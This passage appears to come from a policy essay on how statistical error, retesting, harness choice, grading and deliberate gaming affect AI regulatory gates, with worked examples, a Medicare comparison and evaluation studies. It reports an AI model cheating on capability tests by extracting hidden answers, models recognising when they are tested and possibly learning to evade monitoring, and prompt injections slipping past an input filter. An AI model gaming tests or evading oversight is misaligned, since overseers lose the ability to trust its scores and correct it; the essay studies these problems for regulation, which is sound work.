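With reasoning, Grok 4 Fast passes narrowly, and its confidence interval extends above 50 per cent only because it allows for error in both directions. xAI rounded the rate to 47 per cent, which could represent as many as 474 lies, right at the stricter limit of 47.4 per cent. Because results can be this close, a rule that uses confidence bounds should require developers to report counts.

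Larch's test is much smaller, with 200 tasks, so its standard error is about seven tasks. Its score of 123 is compatible with a true level from about 110 to 136. The regulator could be 95 per cent confident that a model was above the cut-off of 120 only if it completed at least 132 tasks, and equally confident that it was below only if it completed 108 or fewer. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks.

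### Fifty-nine answers without a failure

xAI's other limit allowed a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The formula above is no use when a model fails no questions at all, because it then gives a standard error of zero, even after a test of three questions.

It is better to calculate how often a bad model would pass. A model that answers exactly 1 in 20 restricted questions refuses each one with probability 0.95, and refuses n in a row with probability 0.95^n. This is 5.1 per cent for 58 questions and 4.8 per cent for 59, so a regulator needs 59 refusals without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 20. If the rule allows one failure, the regulator needs 93 questions, and if it allows two, 124.

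A good model will often miss the pass mark on a 59-question test that allows no failures. A model that answers only 1 restricted question in 50 would pass just 30 per cent of the time. With 1,000 questions, the regulator could allow 38 failures at the same level of confidence, and that model would almost always pass.

The Grok 4.1 card reports that the input filter, the software that screens such questions before they reach the model, missed 3 per cent of restricted biology requests and 0 per cent of chemistry ones, rounded to the nearest whole per cent. But the card doesn't give the number of requests xAI tried. Three misses in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 7.6 per cent, and 30 in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 4 per cent. When the requests included prompt injections, instructions designed to trick the filter, it missed 20 per cent in biology and 12 per cent in chemistry.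 The model might still refuse a request that the filter lets through, so these aren't quite the rates that xAI's limit applied to.

### Taking the test again

Suppose a model's true dishonesty rate is 52 per cent. On 1,000 questions it will score below 50 about 10 per cent of the time. If the developer may take the test five times, with new questions each time, and submit the best result, the chance of at least one pass is

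1 − (1 − 0.103)^5 = 0.42

or 42 per cent. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. A developer that tests five nearly identical versions of a model and releases the one with the best score has made the same selection, perhaps without noticing.

Averaging the five results has the opposite effect, because it amounts to one test of 5,000 questions, which the model would pass only about 0.2 per cent of the time. A rule can therefore allow retests safely if the developer registers each attempt in advance and all the results count. If the regulator prefers to accept any single pass, it can make each attempt harder by requiring 99 per cent confidence instead of 95. A model exactly at the limit would then have about a 5 per cent chance of passing at least once in five tries. On 1,000 questions, the passing score would fall from 47.4 to about 46.3 per cent.

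Five runs on the same questions are not fully independent. A model lies on some questions nearly every time and on others hardly ever, so its score varies less between runs than the formula predicts. If a model lies 90 per cent of the time on half the questions and 14 per cent of the time on the other half, its average is again 52 per cent, but the best of five runs will pass only about 12 per cent of the time. The smaller variation is slightly misleading because it reflects how the model does on these questions, whereas the public has an interest in questions that nobody has written yet.

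For a capability trigger, the best of several attempts may be the right score, since an attacker who fails can try again. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes a method that sorts tasks by difficulty and plots the model's success rate at each level. The model's capability is set at the difficulty where the success rate crosses a threshold chosen in advance, such as 10 per cent. Even a rate that low matters, because an attacker with a 10 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts.

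Low success rates are also hard to measure. If a level has ten tasks and each is attempted once, a model with a true success rate of 10 per cent will fail all ten about 35 per cent of the time, and the regulator will then place it at too low a level. Irregular recommends running each evaluation several times because the results are inconsistent.

### Errors that more questions do not remove

Chance error shrinks as the test grows, but other errors stay the same size. For example, a model might score 60 per cent in a regulator's standard harness and 90 per cent in its developer's harness, which manages the model's context better.

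That 30-point gap would be about ten times the 3.1-point margin for a thousand-question test, and a rule with a cut-off anywhere between the two scores would give opposite results depending on the harness. The standard harness is fairer for ranking developers. But a capability trigger is supposed to catch what people can do with a model, so the higher score is more relevant if customers can obtain something like the better harness. If a rule specifies only the test, whoever runs it can choose the harness.

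Adding even one line of text can change a score substantially. xAI tested Grok 4 Fast on MASK with and without an instruction to answer factual questions truthfully and not to mislead the user.

| Grok 4 Fast | Deployed instructions | With the added honesty line |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 47% | 21% |
| Without reasoning | 63% | 54% |

The line asking for honesty lowered the dishonesty rate by 26 points in one mode and 9 in the other, but the version that xAI deployed didn't include it. Grok 4's instructions did ask for honesty, so its rate of 43 per cent and Grok 4 Fast's 47 per cent were measured under different conditions. Reasoning lowered the rate by 16 points in Grok 4 Fast but raised it by three in Grok 4.1, so a regulator couldn't test one mode and apply a standard correction for the other.

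Scores on tests of dangerous abilities also depend on how hard the tester tries to bring those abilities out, which evaluators call elicitation. More thinking time alone can raise a score. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), moving the model up one effort setting raises its score on an electrical engineering test from 53 to 60 per cent, but adds less than a point on a coding test.

Refusals can also look like inability. On an internal xAI test with 29 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused two, and xAI left those out of its score of 52.1 per cent. If every task had equal weight and refusals counted as failures, the score would be 48.5 per cent. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) advises developers to separate refusals from real limits on ability and to word the same request in several ways.

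Grading introduces a further error. Many evaluations use one AI model to judge another's answers. Suppose the judge recognises 90 per cent of lies and mistakes 5 per cent of honest answers for lies. A model that lies 52 per cent of the time would then have an expected score of

(0.90 × 52) + (0.05 × 48) = 49.2 per cent

and would usually pass. A larger test would only make the regulator more certain of the wrong number. The remedy is to have people check a sample of the judge's decisions, estimate both error rates and correct the score.

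Sometimes the definition of a wrong answer changes instead. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a dishonesty rate of 0.67 per cent on "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. Grok 4.6 scored 1.90 per cent on the same version. The change is defensible because playing a role isn't lying, but many of MASK's questions put the model in a role. Neither card gives the same model's score under both kinds of grading, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 49 per cent came from greater honesty. The number of questions is also unclear, because a single run on 1,000 questions can't produce a rate of 0.67 per cent. xAI must have changed the number, left some out or averaged several runs. By then xAI treated the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

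Scores can also be wrong because of mistakes in testing. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that the refusal results in its earlier model cards came only from English prompts, although the test was meant to cover six languages. Those cards had reported answer rates of about zero. With all the languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7 per cent of harmful requests when using reasoning and 5 per cent when not, though some of that increase may come from the model rather than the languages. The test had several thousand prompts, so its chance error was below one percentage point and could not have revealed the mistake. xAI made a similar correction to the Grok 4.6 card, revising its MASK result five days after publication without listing the old figure beside the new one.

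### Questions that resemble each other

The standard error assumes that each question provides separate evidence. MASK's items fall into six categories. One of these builds on another by taking well-known facts and testing whether a model will stand by a falsehood it has already told about them. A model that lies in one such conversation will probably lie in others like it.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions in 100 families of ten, and the correlation between answers within a family is 0.2. The usual correction divides the number of questions by

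1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

The test is then only as precise as one with about 357 unrelated questions. Its margin of error grows from 3.1 points to 5.2, and the highest score that passes at 95 per cent confidence falls from 47.4 to about 45.6. Adding more questions to the same 100 families helps less and less, and could never make the test more precise than one with 500 unrelated questions, so its makers would need to add new families to exceed that limit.

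### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

The simplest decision rule compares the score with the cut-off and makes no allowance for measurement error. xAI's framework seems to have worked this way, since it contained no mention of a margin. A rule can instead require the developer to show with 95 per cent confidence that its model is below the limit, or require the regulator to show that it is above. It can also include a guard band, a fixed margin between the cut-off and the score at which the rule takes effect. The table shows how often models with different true rates would pass a limit of 50 per cent on 1,000 unrelated questions.

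| True dishonesty rate | Score below 50% | Developer must show it is below (47.4% or less) | Regulator must show it is above (52.6% or less passes) | Guard band of 5 points (45% or less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 99% | 81% | Nearly 100% | 26% |
| 48% | 90% | 35% | Nearly 100% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 95% | Under 1% |
| 52% | 10% | Under 1% | 65% | Nearly 0% |
| 54% | Under 1% | Nearly 0% | 19% | Nearly 0% |

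Comparing the score alone with the cut-off divides the doubt about equally, which is reasonable if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If the developer has to prove its case, it bears the risk of error, and a model with a true rate of 48 per cent will fail about two times in three. The public bears that risk if the regulator has to prove its case. The burden of proof also gives each side different incentives about test length. A developer that must prove its model safe has a reason to pay for more questions, but one that benefits from doubt would prefer a short test.

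A guard band is cruder than a confidence bound, but it can cover errors that the bound leaves out. A regulator that knows scores vary by several points between harnesses can set the margin to allow for this. The margin in the European road test for cars favoured manufacturers, but the margin for a capability trigger would more naturally favour the public, so the trigger would apply below the cut-off. The width should be based on data, because a band wide enough to cover a 30-point gap between harnesses would catch many harmless models.

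The regulator can decide which way to err by comparing the harm from each kind of mistake. If letting a dangerous model through does nine times as much harm as blocking a safe one, the regulator should block any model with more than a 1 in 10 chance of being dangerous. For Larch's rule, with nothing else known about a model and no error except chance, that would mean blocking from about 112 tasks upwards instead of 120. Legislators could debate the ratio of nine openly, which would be better than debating the number of tasks.

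The regulator could also add a third outcome, "undetermined, test again". On MASK, scores up to 47.4 per cent would pass, scores above 52.6 would fail, and those in between would lead to a new test. Similarly, Scale AI ranks one model above another only if their 95 per cent intervals don't overlap, which on 500 questions takes a difference of almost nine points near the middle of the scale. According to Frontier Model Forum, developers also treat a score close to a threshold as a reason for deeper testing. They may start with a benchmark that takes little effort to run, then test for one skill that an attacker would lack, and finally have people act out much of an attack. This has an advantage over a simple retest because the later methods don't share all the errors of the first.

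Testing again may not resolve the doubt. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that a model's rate is under 50 per cent, the regulator needs nearly 1,000 questions if the true rate is 46 per cent, about 3,900 if it is 48, and more than 15,000 if it is 49. The rule needs a maximum number of tests and a default decision if the result is still unclear after the last one. Otherwise, a developer whose model stays on sale during testing has an incentive to keep the result unclear.

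### Medicare used both rules on the same data

Medicare has tried two of these rules at once on hospital readmissions, which are patients' unplanned returns within 30 days. In *Mixed Messages to Consumers From Medicare*, Meddings and colleagues (2018) compared the grades on Medicare's public website with the penalties Medicare imposed in 2015. Both the grades and the penalties were based on the same hospital stays, from July 2010 to June 2013, and adjusted in the same way for how ill the patients were.

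To grade a hospital, Medicare calculated a 95 per cent interval around the hospital's rate. The grade was "worse" only if the whole interval was above the national rate, "better" only if it was all below, and "no different" otherwise. To decide the penalty, Medicare divided the hospital's predicted readmissions by the number expected at an average hospital with similar patients. It counted any ratio above 1.0 as excessive, however uncertain the ratio was.

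Of 2,956 hospitals with a grade for heart failure, 2,717 were "no different" and 119 were "worse". The penalty rule counted 1,321 of the "no different" hospitals as having excessive readmissions. If Medicare had required the same confidence for penalties as for grades, it would have found excess heart failure readmissions at 119 hospitals instead of 1,440. The results for heart attacks were similar, with 1,046 of 2,130 "no different" hospitals counted as having excessive readmissions.

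Medicare made the problem worse by applying the rule to five conditions. Of the hospitals in the study, 2,591 (83 per cent) received a penalty, and more than half of those penalised had excessive readmissions for only one or two conditions. Of the 120 hospitals graded "better" for heart failure, 60 paid a penalty because of other conditions. If each ratio were a coin toss, 31 hospitals in 32 would exceed the average for at least one condition. An AI rule with several tests has the same problem. With five unrelated safety floors that each wrongly fail a good model 10 per cent of the time, a good model would fail at least one 41 per cent of the time.

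Meddings and colleagues argue that the conflicting signals weaken both the grades and the penalties. Medicare's penalties are partly defensible, however, because they ranged up to 3 per cent of its payments and depended on the size of the excess, so a hospital just over the cut-off lost little. Ignoring uncertainty is much more tolerable for a sliding payment than for a ban. The cautious grades had a drawback too, since patients choosing between hospitals learned almost nothing when 92 per cent of hospitals had the same grade. It can make sense to require more confidence before imposing a harsher consequence, but Medicare required more for the grades than for the penalties.

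### What a reporting period can estimate

Some of these errors are easy to measure before any penalty applies, while others would take more models than exist.

| Source of error | What to do during the reporting period | Systems needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Record the result on every question and the family it belongs to | One |
| Variation between runs | Run the test ten times on each model | About ten |
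| Grader mistakes | Have people recheck about 400 answers from each model | Every new model |
| Harness and instructions | Run each model in at least two set-ups | About 30 |
| Weak elicitation | Let outside teams try to raise the score | No fixed number |
| Dangerous models that pass | Compare scores with evidence of real danger | At least 59 dangerous ones |

The quantities in the first two rows can be measured quickly. Ten runs on one model estimate how much its results vary, typically to within 25 per cent of the true value. Ten runs on each of ten models reduce that error to about 7 per cent if the models vary to a similar degree, and a regulator could do this in weeks. Rechecking 400 answers measures a grader error rate of 5 per cent to within about two percentage points, but the check has to be repeated for each new model because a grader that recognises one model's evasive answers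 may miss another's.

Measuring the harness's effect takes longer because the effect differs between models, as the effect of reasoning did between Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1. Suppose ten models are each scored on two harnesses, and the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of 8 points across models. With so few models, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 5.5 to 14.6 points, which is too wide a range for setting a guard band. With 30 models, the range would narrow to between 6.4 and 10.8. xAI published seven model cards with MASK results between August 2025 and August 2026, so five developers releasing at that pace would supply enough models in a year. But models from one developer tend to resemble each other, so they would provide somewhat less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

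Outside teams can show that a developer's score was too low, but not that their own score is the highest possible. The last row is even harder to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that a trigger misses fewer than 1 dangerous model in 20, the regulator would need to see it catch 59 dangerous models without a miss, for the same reason that a refusal test needs 59 questions. A regulator can't expect to collect that many during a reporting period, and it would first need to establish, without using the test, that they were dangerous.

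## How developers and models respond when a score counts

During a reporting period, a regulator learns how scores relate to danger while bad scores have few consequences. Once a score can keep a product off the market, developers will look for ways to improve it, and some of those ways won't reduce the danger. A test that predicted harm well in the reporting year may therefore predict it badly in the first year of enforcement, even if the questions are the same.

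Two rules of thumb from the 1970s describe the problem. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once it is used for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The American psychologist Campbell (1976), writing about social programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, set out what is now called Campbell's law: the more people rely on a number for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. His example was school tests, which are a good guide to what pupils know under normal teaching but become less reliable when scores are the goal of the teaching.

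Campbell's law covers damage to both a measure and the thing it measures. Medicare's four-hour target for antibiotics is a good example because doctors gave more antibiotics to people who turned out not to have pneumonia. But the law doesn't predict how quickly or how much a measure will degrade, and European diesel cars did become cleaner under a binding limit.

### What Larch's developer could do

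Suppose the rule bars general release at 120 or more of the 200 intrusion tasks, and Larch still completes 123 when enforcement begins. If the developer removed hacking material from the training data and built a version that really was less useful to criminals, the rule would have worked.

The developer could also train to the test, teaching Larch to refuse or fail tasks resembling those 200 while leaving its other capabilities intact. It could report selectively, testing eight versions and submitting the one that scored 118. It could redefine the measured system by submitting Larch with its tools switched off and selling it with them on. It could delay by submitting results for an older version while the new one is already in use. Or it could keep Larch for its own staff, since a rule about release doesn't cover internal use. On a public register, a safer Larch and one trained only to fail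 these tasks would both appear as 118.

At a capability trigger, the reporting period may reward the opposite of what enforcement rewards. A high score on intrusion tasks helps sell a model to security teams, so while the score carries no penalty, the developer has a reason to bring out everything the model can do. After enforcement begins, the developer would rather score just below the trigger. Most of the evidence on gaming comes from leaderboards, where everyone wants a high score, so it applies fairly directly to safety floors. At triggers, developers would instead try to lower their scores, which is presumably easier than raising them.

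### Choosing the best of many entries

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and sets the chance that model i beats model j at

π_i ÷ (π_i + π_j)

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena let developers test unreleased versions anonymously and publish a rating only for the one they released. From January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

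As with repeated tests, the best of several ratings will on average be too high, even if the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice, and the copies received 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

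Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the size of the effect, replying that the two copies had overlapping confidence intervals and that a simulated gain of 100 points depended on a spread the researchers had chosen. (The paper reports this gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.) Arena estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this advantage shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

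Arena is right that new votes remove gains due to luck. Each copy's rating was uncertain by about 21 points either way, and at that precision chance alone would lift the best of 27 identical versions by about 22 points. But part of the 38-point gap between the two candidates may be real, and new votes wouldn't remove that part. Arena considers testing several versions a service because it helps developers find their best model. Any benefit to others depends on whether a version that does well on Arena also does well elsewhere.

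Singh and colleagues have some evidence that a higher Arena score might not reflect greater general ability. They trained three versions of a small model, using data that was 0, 30 or 70 per cent from Arena. Against a fixed opponent on 500 Arena questions, the win rate rose from 23.5 to 42.7 and then 49.9 per cent as the share of Arena data increased. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, the same versions scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent. Arena reasonably objects that an AI judge decided those wins, so the gain on the live leaderboard could be different. Some of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The experiment is still a clear example of training to the test, because only the training mixture changed.

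Some questions on Arena recur, which may make it easier to train for, even though visitors can ask anything they like. Of the questions the researchers collected from December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

A leaderboard can correct an inflated rating after a model is released. LMArena's policy (2025) is to label a rating based on pre-release votes "preliminary" until enough new votes come in, though developers may still test several versions privately. A release gate has less room for correction, because the model has already been released on the basis of the inflated score. The gate could grant a provisional pass and require a retest of the released version a few weeks later, but that would be useless for a model whose weights anyone can download.

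Llama 4 is also an example of a redefined system. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, when leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score may have been accurate for the model tested, but customers couldn't get one model with all of those scores. A rule can reduce this risk by tying each score to an exact version and its settings, and by having someone test the product through an ordinary customer account.

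### Shading the numbers between audits

After release, a company may have to report on the same system many times. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, built a simulator of this. In each of 12 rounds, a company reports a rate, where higher is better. The auditor examines some rounds, learns their true rates, and flags any report that differs from the true rate by more than 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95 per cent margin.

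Burnat and Davidson programmed five ways for a company to distort its report. The company can submit figures that are two rounds old, add 5 points every time, or pick the most favourable of five estimates. It can also cut its sample from 1,000 cases to 100 and add 5 points when the true rate is poor, or add 5 points only in rounds that the auditor will skip. The table shows the average number of rounds before the auditor flagged a report. "Never" means not within the 12 rounds.

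| Audit policy | Adds 5 points every round | Adds 5 points and cuts the sample | Adds 5 points only between audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, date announced | 5.0 | Never | Never |
| Every third round, announced | 2.0 | Never | Never |
| Four random rounds, announced | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Every third round, minimum sample of 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Never |
| Two audits, then every round after a suspicious gap | 4.0 | Never | Never |

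With audits every third round, the auditor took 2.7 rounds to flag the company that picked among five estimates and 6.4 rounds to flag the one that used old figures. Cutting the sample from 1,000 cases to 100 can hide an extra 5 points because it raises the margin of error from 3.1 points to 9.8. Requiring a minimum sample size prevents this, but it also penalises an honest company that has few cases.

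Cheating between audits worked only because the company knew the dates. When the auditor drew four rounds at random and kept them secret, it took an average of 1.3 rounds to catch a company that always added 5 points and 2.1 rounds to catch one that guessed at the dates. It caught both in all 30 runs.

All of these data are synthetic. The simulator has no profits or penalties, so it can't show which of these tricks a company would find worthwhile, and Burnat and Davidson don't estimate how common they are. They chose the 5-point bias because it is detectable in a large sample but not in a small one. Unlike AI evaluators, the simulated auditor learns the true rate whenever it looks, whereas someone auditing Larch can only give it another test.

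### Keeping the model inside the company

A developer can avoid a release gate by not releasing the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how four sets of rules, as of January 2026, treat models that only a developer's own staff use. Such models often have fewer safeguards than public ones, and they may be able to read and change the company's code and start new training runs.

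California's and New York's laws explicitly cover internal use and require quarterly summaries, but they leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined and provide no independent way to verify the summaries. The EU's AI Act seems to cover a system that a developer puts into service for its own use, though the detailed report on a general-purpose model is due only when the developer places the model on the market. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in Congress would be enforced only on release. The government could demand a developer's code and model weights, but only if it already knew which developer to ask.

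If legislators wanted to keep intrusion skills away from criminals, keeping Larch inside the company meets that aim, provided nobody steals it. It is avoidance if they also worried about what Larch might do with access to its developer's own systems, or about its help in building a more capable successor. A rule with those aims would have to apply from the first internal use, which is harder to administer because staff can keep retraining and reconnecting an internal model without ever producing a finished version to test.

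Internal use could also mislead a regulator who compares the register before and after enforcement. During the reporting period, a developer has little reason to keep its best model off the register. Once a high score can block a release, the developer may use that model only internally and never submit it. The top scores on the register would then fall while the most capable models kept improving, and the regulator might mistake the lower scores for success.

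### Three scores for one model

Models can distort their own scores. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Sol sometimes obtained information about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids, and it detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same harness.

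| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The two higher estimates are therefore far longer than any task METR tested. Leaving out the cheating runs also removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI, and on the general trend, to judge that Sol wasn't far ahead of the best existing models.

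A trigger set at 40 hours would have cleared Sol under METR's usual method and stopped it under either of the others. Larch's result could also depend on the counting method, though its scores would differ less. Suppose it completed ten of its 123 tasks by exploiting a bug in the harness. Its score is 123 if those tasks count as successes and 113 if they count as failures. If the regulator leaves them out, Larch has completed 113 of 190, equivalent to 119 of 200. Larch passes under two of these methods and fails under one.

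The right way to score cheating depends on the purpose of the rule. If the test is meant to measure programming skill, a stolen answer should count as a failure. If the rule is triggered by hacking ability, getting around a test's restrictions may be the skill it is meant to detect, so doing so should not lower the model's score. If the rule sets a minimum standard for safety, cheating could itself be the misconduct. A reporting period would give the regulator real cases to help it decide how to score cheating before penalties begin, but only if evaluators keep the full logs and read them. The regulator would also need to standardize the instructions given to models, because METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

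### When a model recognises the test

Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently. METR observed that Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment, but its post gives no estimate of how much this changed the results. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misconduct. METR says it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

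When a model must meet a minimum safety score, a rising score may mean that the model is safer or only that it does better on the test. A period of reporting scores without penalties does little to show which. A developer may wait until penalties begin before gaming a test, but a model that behaves well only in tests could do so from the first day. Its scores before and after enforcement would then match, and both would overstate its safety.

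Enforcement could unintentionally favour models that recognise when they are being tested. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions of a model against a minimum safety score and keeps the one that scores highest. If some versions scored well because they were better at recognising the test, the developer would be more likely to pick one of those.

### Secret questions

A held-out test is the usual defence against training to the test, but it is hard to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's computers. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who serve their own models to Arena receive every question put to those models. A regulator that sends Larch 200 secret tasks over the internet has handed them to the developer, unless a contract or the technical set-up stops the developer from keeping them. Running the model on the regulator's own machines would solve this, but the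 regulator would need expensive hardware and strong protection against theft of the model.

Secret questions may also measure something slightly different from public ones. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explored this in a simulated market with six developers, 51 groups of customers, a regulator, funders and the press. Each developer has a separate ability level in each of six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. A benchmark score is a weighted average of those levels, and customers' satisfaction is an average of the same levels weighted by their needs. The researchers compared the gap between score and satisfaction when all 13 benchmarks were public with the gap when all were private.

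In 10 runs where language models made the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator, private tests narrowed the gap on 10 benchmarks and widened it on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in every run. In 50 runs that used fixed rules instead, private tests narrowed the gap on nine benchmarks.

The cause is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a developer scores 80 in reasoning and 50 in knowledge, and the public version of a clinical test gives knowledge 65 per cent of the weight. The developer's score is

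(0.65 × 50) + (0.35 × 80) = 60.5

If the private version happens to weight the two equally, the score rises to 65, even though the model hasn't changed and doctors are no happier with it. In the simulation, developers were strong in reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it, so a private clinical test that leaned towards reasoning inflated their scores.

Secrecy alone had no consistent effect. When Dave and colleagues kept the private weights identical to the public ones, each benchmark's gap widened in 40 to 70 per cent of runs, roughly what chance would produce. In the rule-based runs, at least 93 per cent of the change came from the different weights, and very little came from developers changing what they worked on. The study therefore provides little evidence about how real developers would respond to secret tests, and Dave and colleagues say it does not predict any real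 market. It also leaves out the tests that developers run before deciding on a release. However, it gives regulators a good reason to check that secret items reward the same mix of abilities as the public ones they replace.

### Outside testers, surprise and full records

A developer has a harder time choosing a convenient harness or hiding a bad run when an independent evaluator administers the test. For Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a version without certain safeguards, and access to the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says that this review didn't change its conclusions. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. Under a binding rule, an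 evaluator would need the right to publish and funding that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

Unannounced tests did well in Burnat and Davidson's simulator, but they are poorly suited to a release gate because everyone knows that the test comes before the release. They are more useful after release, when a regulator could test the public version on random dates through ordinary accounts, which might also make the test harder to recognise. The developer would have to accept not knowing when a product might fail, and the regulator would need a budget for year-round testing.

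Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish every result, including those of private versions, and suggest a limit of three versions in testing at once. The main drawback of applying these rules to a deployment gate is that developers might test less. A company that has to publish every poor result from a half-finished model may wait until the model is nearly ready, when problems are more expensive to fix. The regulator could offer a separate practice set and require publication only for attempts on the official test. It would still have to define when a small change creates a new version.

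These measures cannot replace checks on what a model does in use. Reports of misuse, samples of real sessions and monitoring inside the company can reveal behaviour that never appears in a test. METR credits OpenAI's monitoring of internal use with finding several incidents, but says an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot show whether models are merely learning to evade such monitoring. To check this, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's systems. Evidence from real use also accumulates slowly, because sessions contain private information and serious incidents are rare.

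### Whether early publication spoils the test

Publishing scores for a year before penalties begin gives developers a year to practice for the test. In the Arena experiment, a modest amount of training more than doubled the win rate, even though the researchers did not try to tune the training. Most of the harm, however, would come from giving developers the questions or their result on each question. A regulator can avoid this by publishing only the total score, the number of attempts and the test conditions.

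Publication can also expose gaming, though a list of scores isn't enough. Singh and colleagues found the private versions by collecting contests from the site themselves, because the leaderboard listed only released models. Arena imposed no penalties, but if developers will test 27 versions for a leaderboard, they will probably do at least as much for permission to sell. A reporting year in which no gaming is found would be poor evidence that developers won't game the scores later, since some tricks are useful only when a ban is possible.

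To detect models trained to the test, the regulator could write 400 tasks, split them at random, and keep one half unused until enforcement begins. Such a model should then score differently on the familiar half than on the new one. The check is fairly imprecise, because with 200 tasks in each half, the two scores of a model that wasn't trained to the test could differ by 19 tasks by chance. The regulator would also have to pay for twice as many tasks.

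Scores from the reporting period also provide a baseline for spotting results that cluster just under the cut-off. Suppose that models scoring between 110 and 129 were equally likely to fall on either side of 120 before enforcement. If 12 models scored in that range afterwards, 10 or more of them would land below 120 by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. It might take years for 12 models to score that close to the cut-off. A cluster also wouldn't prove cheating, because developers who had honestly reduced their models' hacking ability by just enough would produce the same pattern. The regulator would need outside teams to try to recover the missing ability to tell which had happened.

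## When a gate cannot wait

Developers keep releasing models while a regulator checks whether its test works, and some of those models may be dangerous. The case for waiting depends on whether an untried gate would prevent more harm than it would cause by blocking the wrong models.

### What a month of waiting costs

A regulator that waits T months before enforcing its rule lets through harm of roughly

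T × r × d × H

where r is the number of harmful releases a month, d the share of them that the untried gate would catch, and H the harm from each. In return, the regulator avoids wrongful restrictions that would cost

T × g × f × C

where g is the number of harmless releases a month, f the share that the gate would wrongly block, and C the cost of each block. It also gains whatever the trial adds to the gate's later accuracy.

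The table uses invented figures to work through a year's delay for two gates. One is a safety floor for models that give customers bad advice about bills and refunds, where companies can correct the advice and repay customers. The other is a capability trigger for models that could help a small group carry out a major attack.

| | Bad consumer advice | Help with a major attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful releases a month (r) | 0.5 | 0.02 |
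| Share the gate would catch (d) | 60% | 50% |
| Harm from each (H) | $2 million | $10 billion |
| Harmless releases a month (g) | 4 | 4 |
| Share wrongly blocked (f) | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of each block (C) | $5 million | $50 million |
| Harm let through in 12 months | $7.2 million | $1.2 billion |
| Wrongful restriction avoided in 12 months | $24 million | $240 million |

Delaying the consumer rule yields a net gain of $16.8 million even if nobody learns anything from the trial. Delaying the attack rule results in a net loss of $960 million, or $80 million a month, so the regulator would have to learn a great deal from the trial to justify the delay.

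Suppose the trial halves the share of harmless models wrongly blocked, from 10 to 5 per cent, and raises the share of harmful ones caught from 50 to 60 per cent. Those improvements are worth $30 million a month, or $360 million if the test stays current for another year after the trial. That is much less than the cost of a twelve-month trial. But a three-month trial that achieved the same improvements would cost $240 million, so it would be worth running.

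The regulator should count these improvements as a benefit of waiting only if it couldn't have made them with the gate in force. It can run a test ten times on one model, or recheck a grader's decisions, without letting anything onto the market. Waiting helps when the regulator can learn something only from a release, such as whether criminals use a model that scored 123.

### Why fines can wait longer than bans

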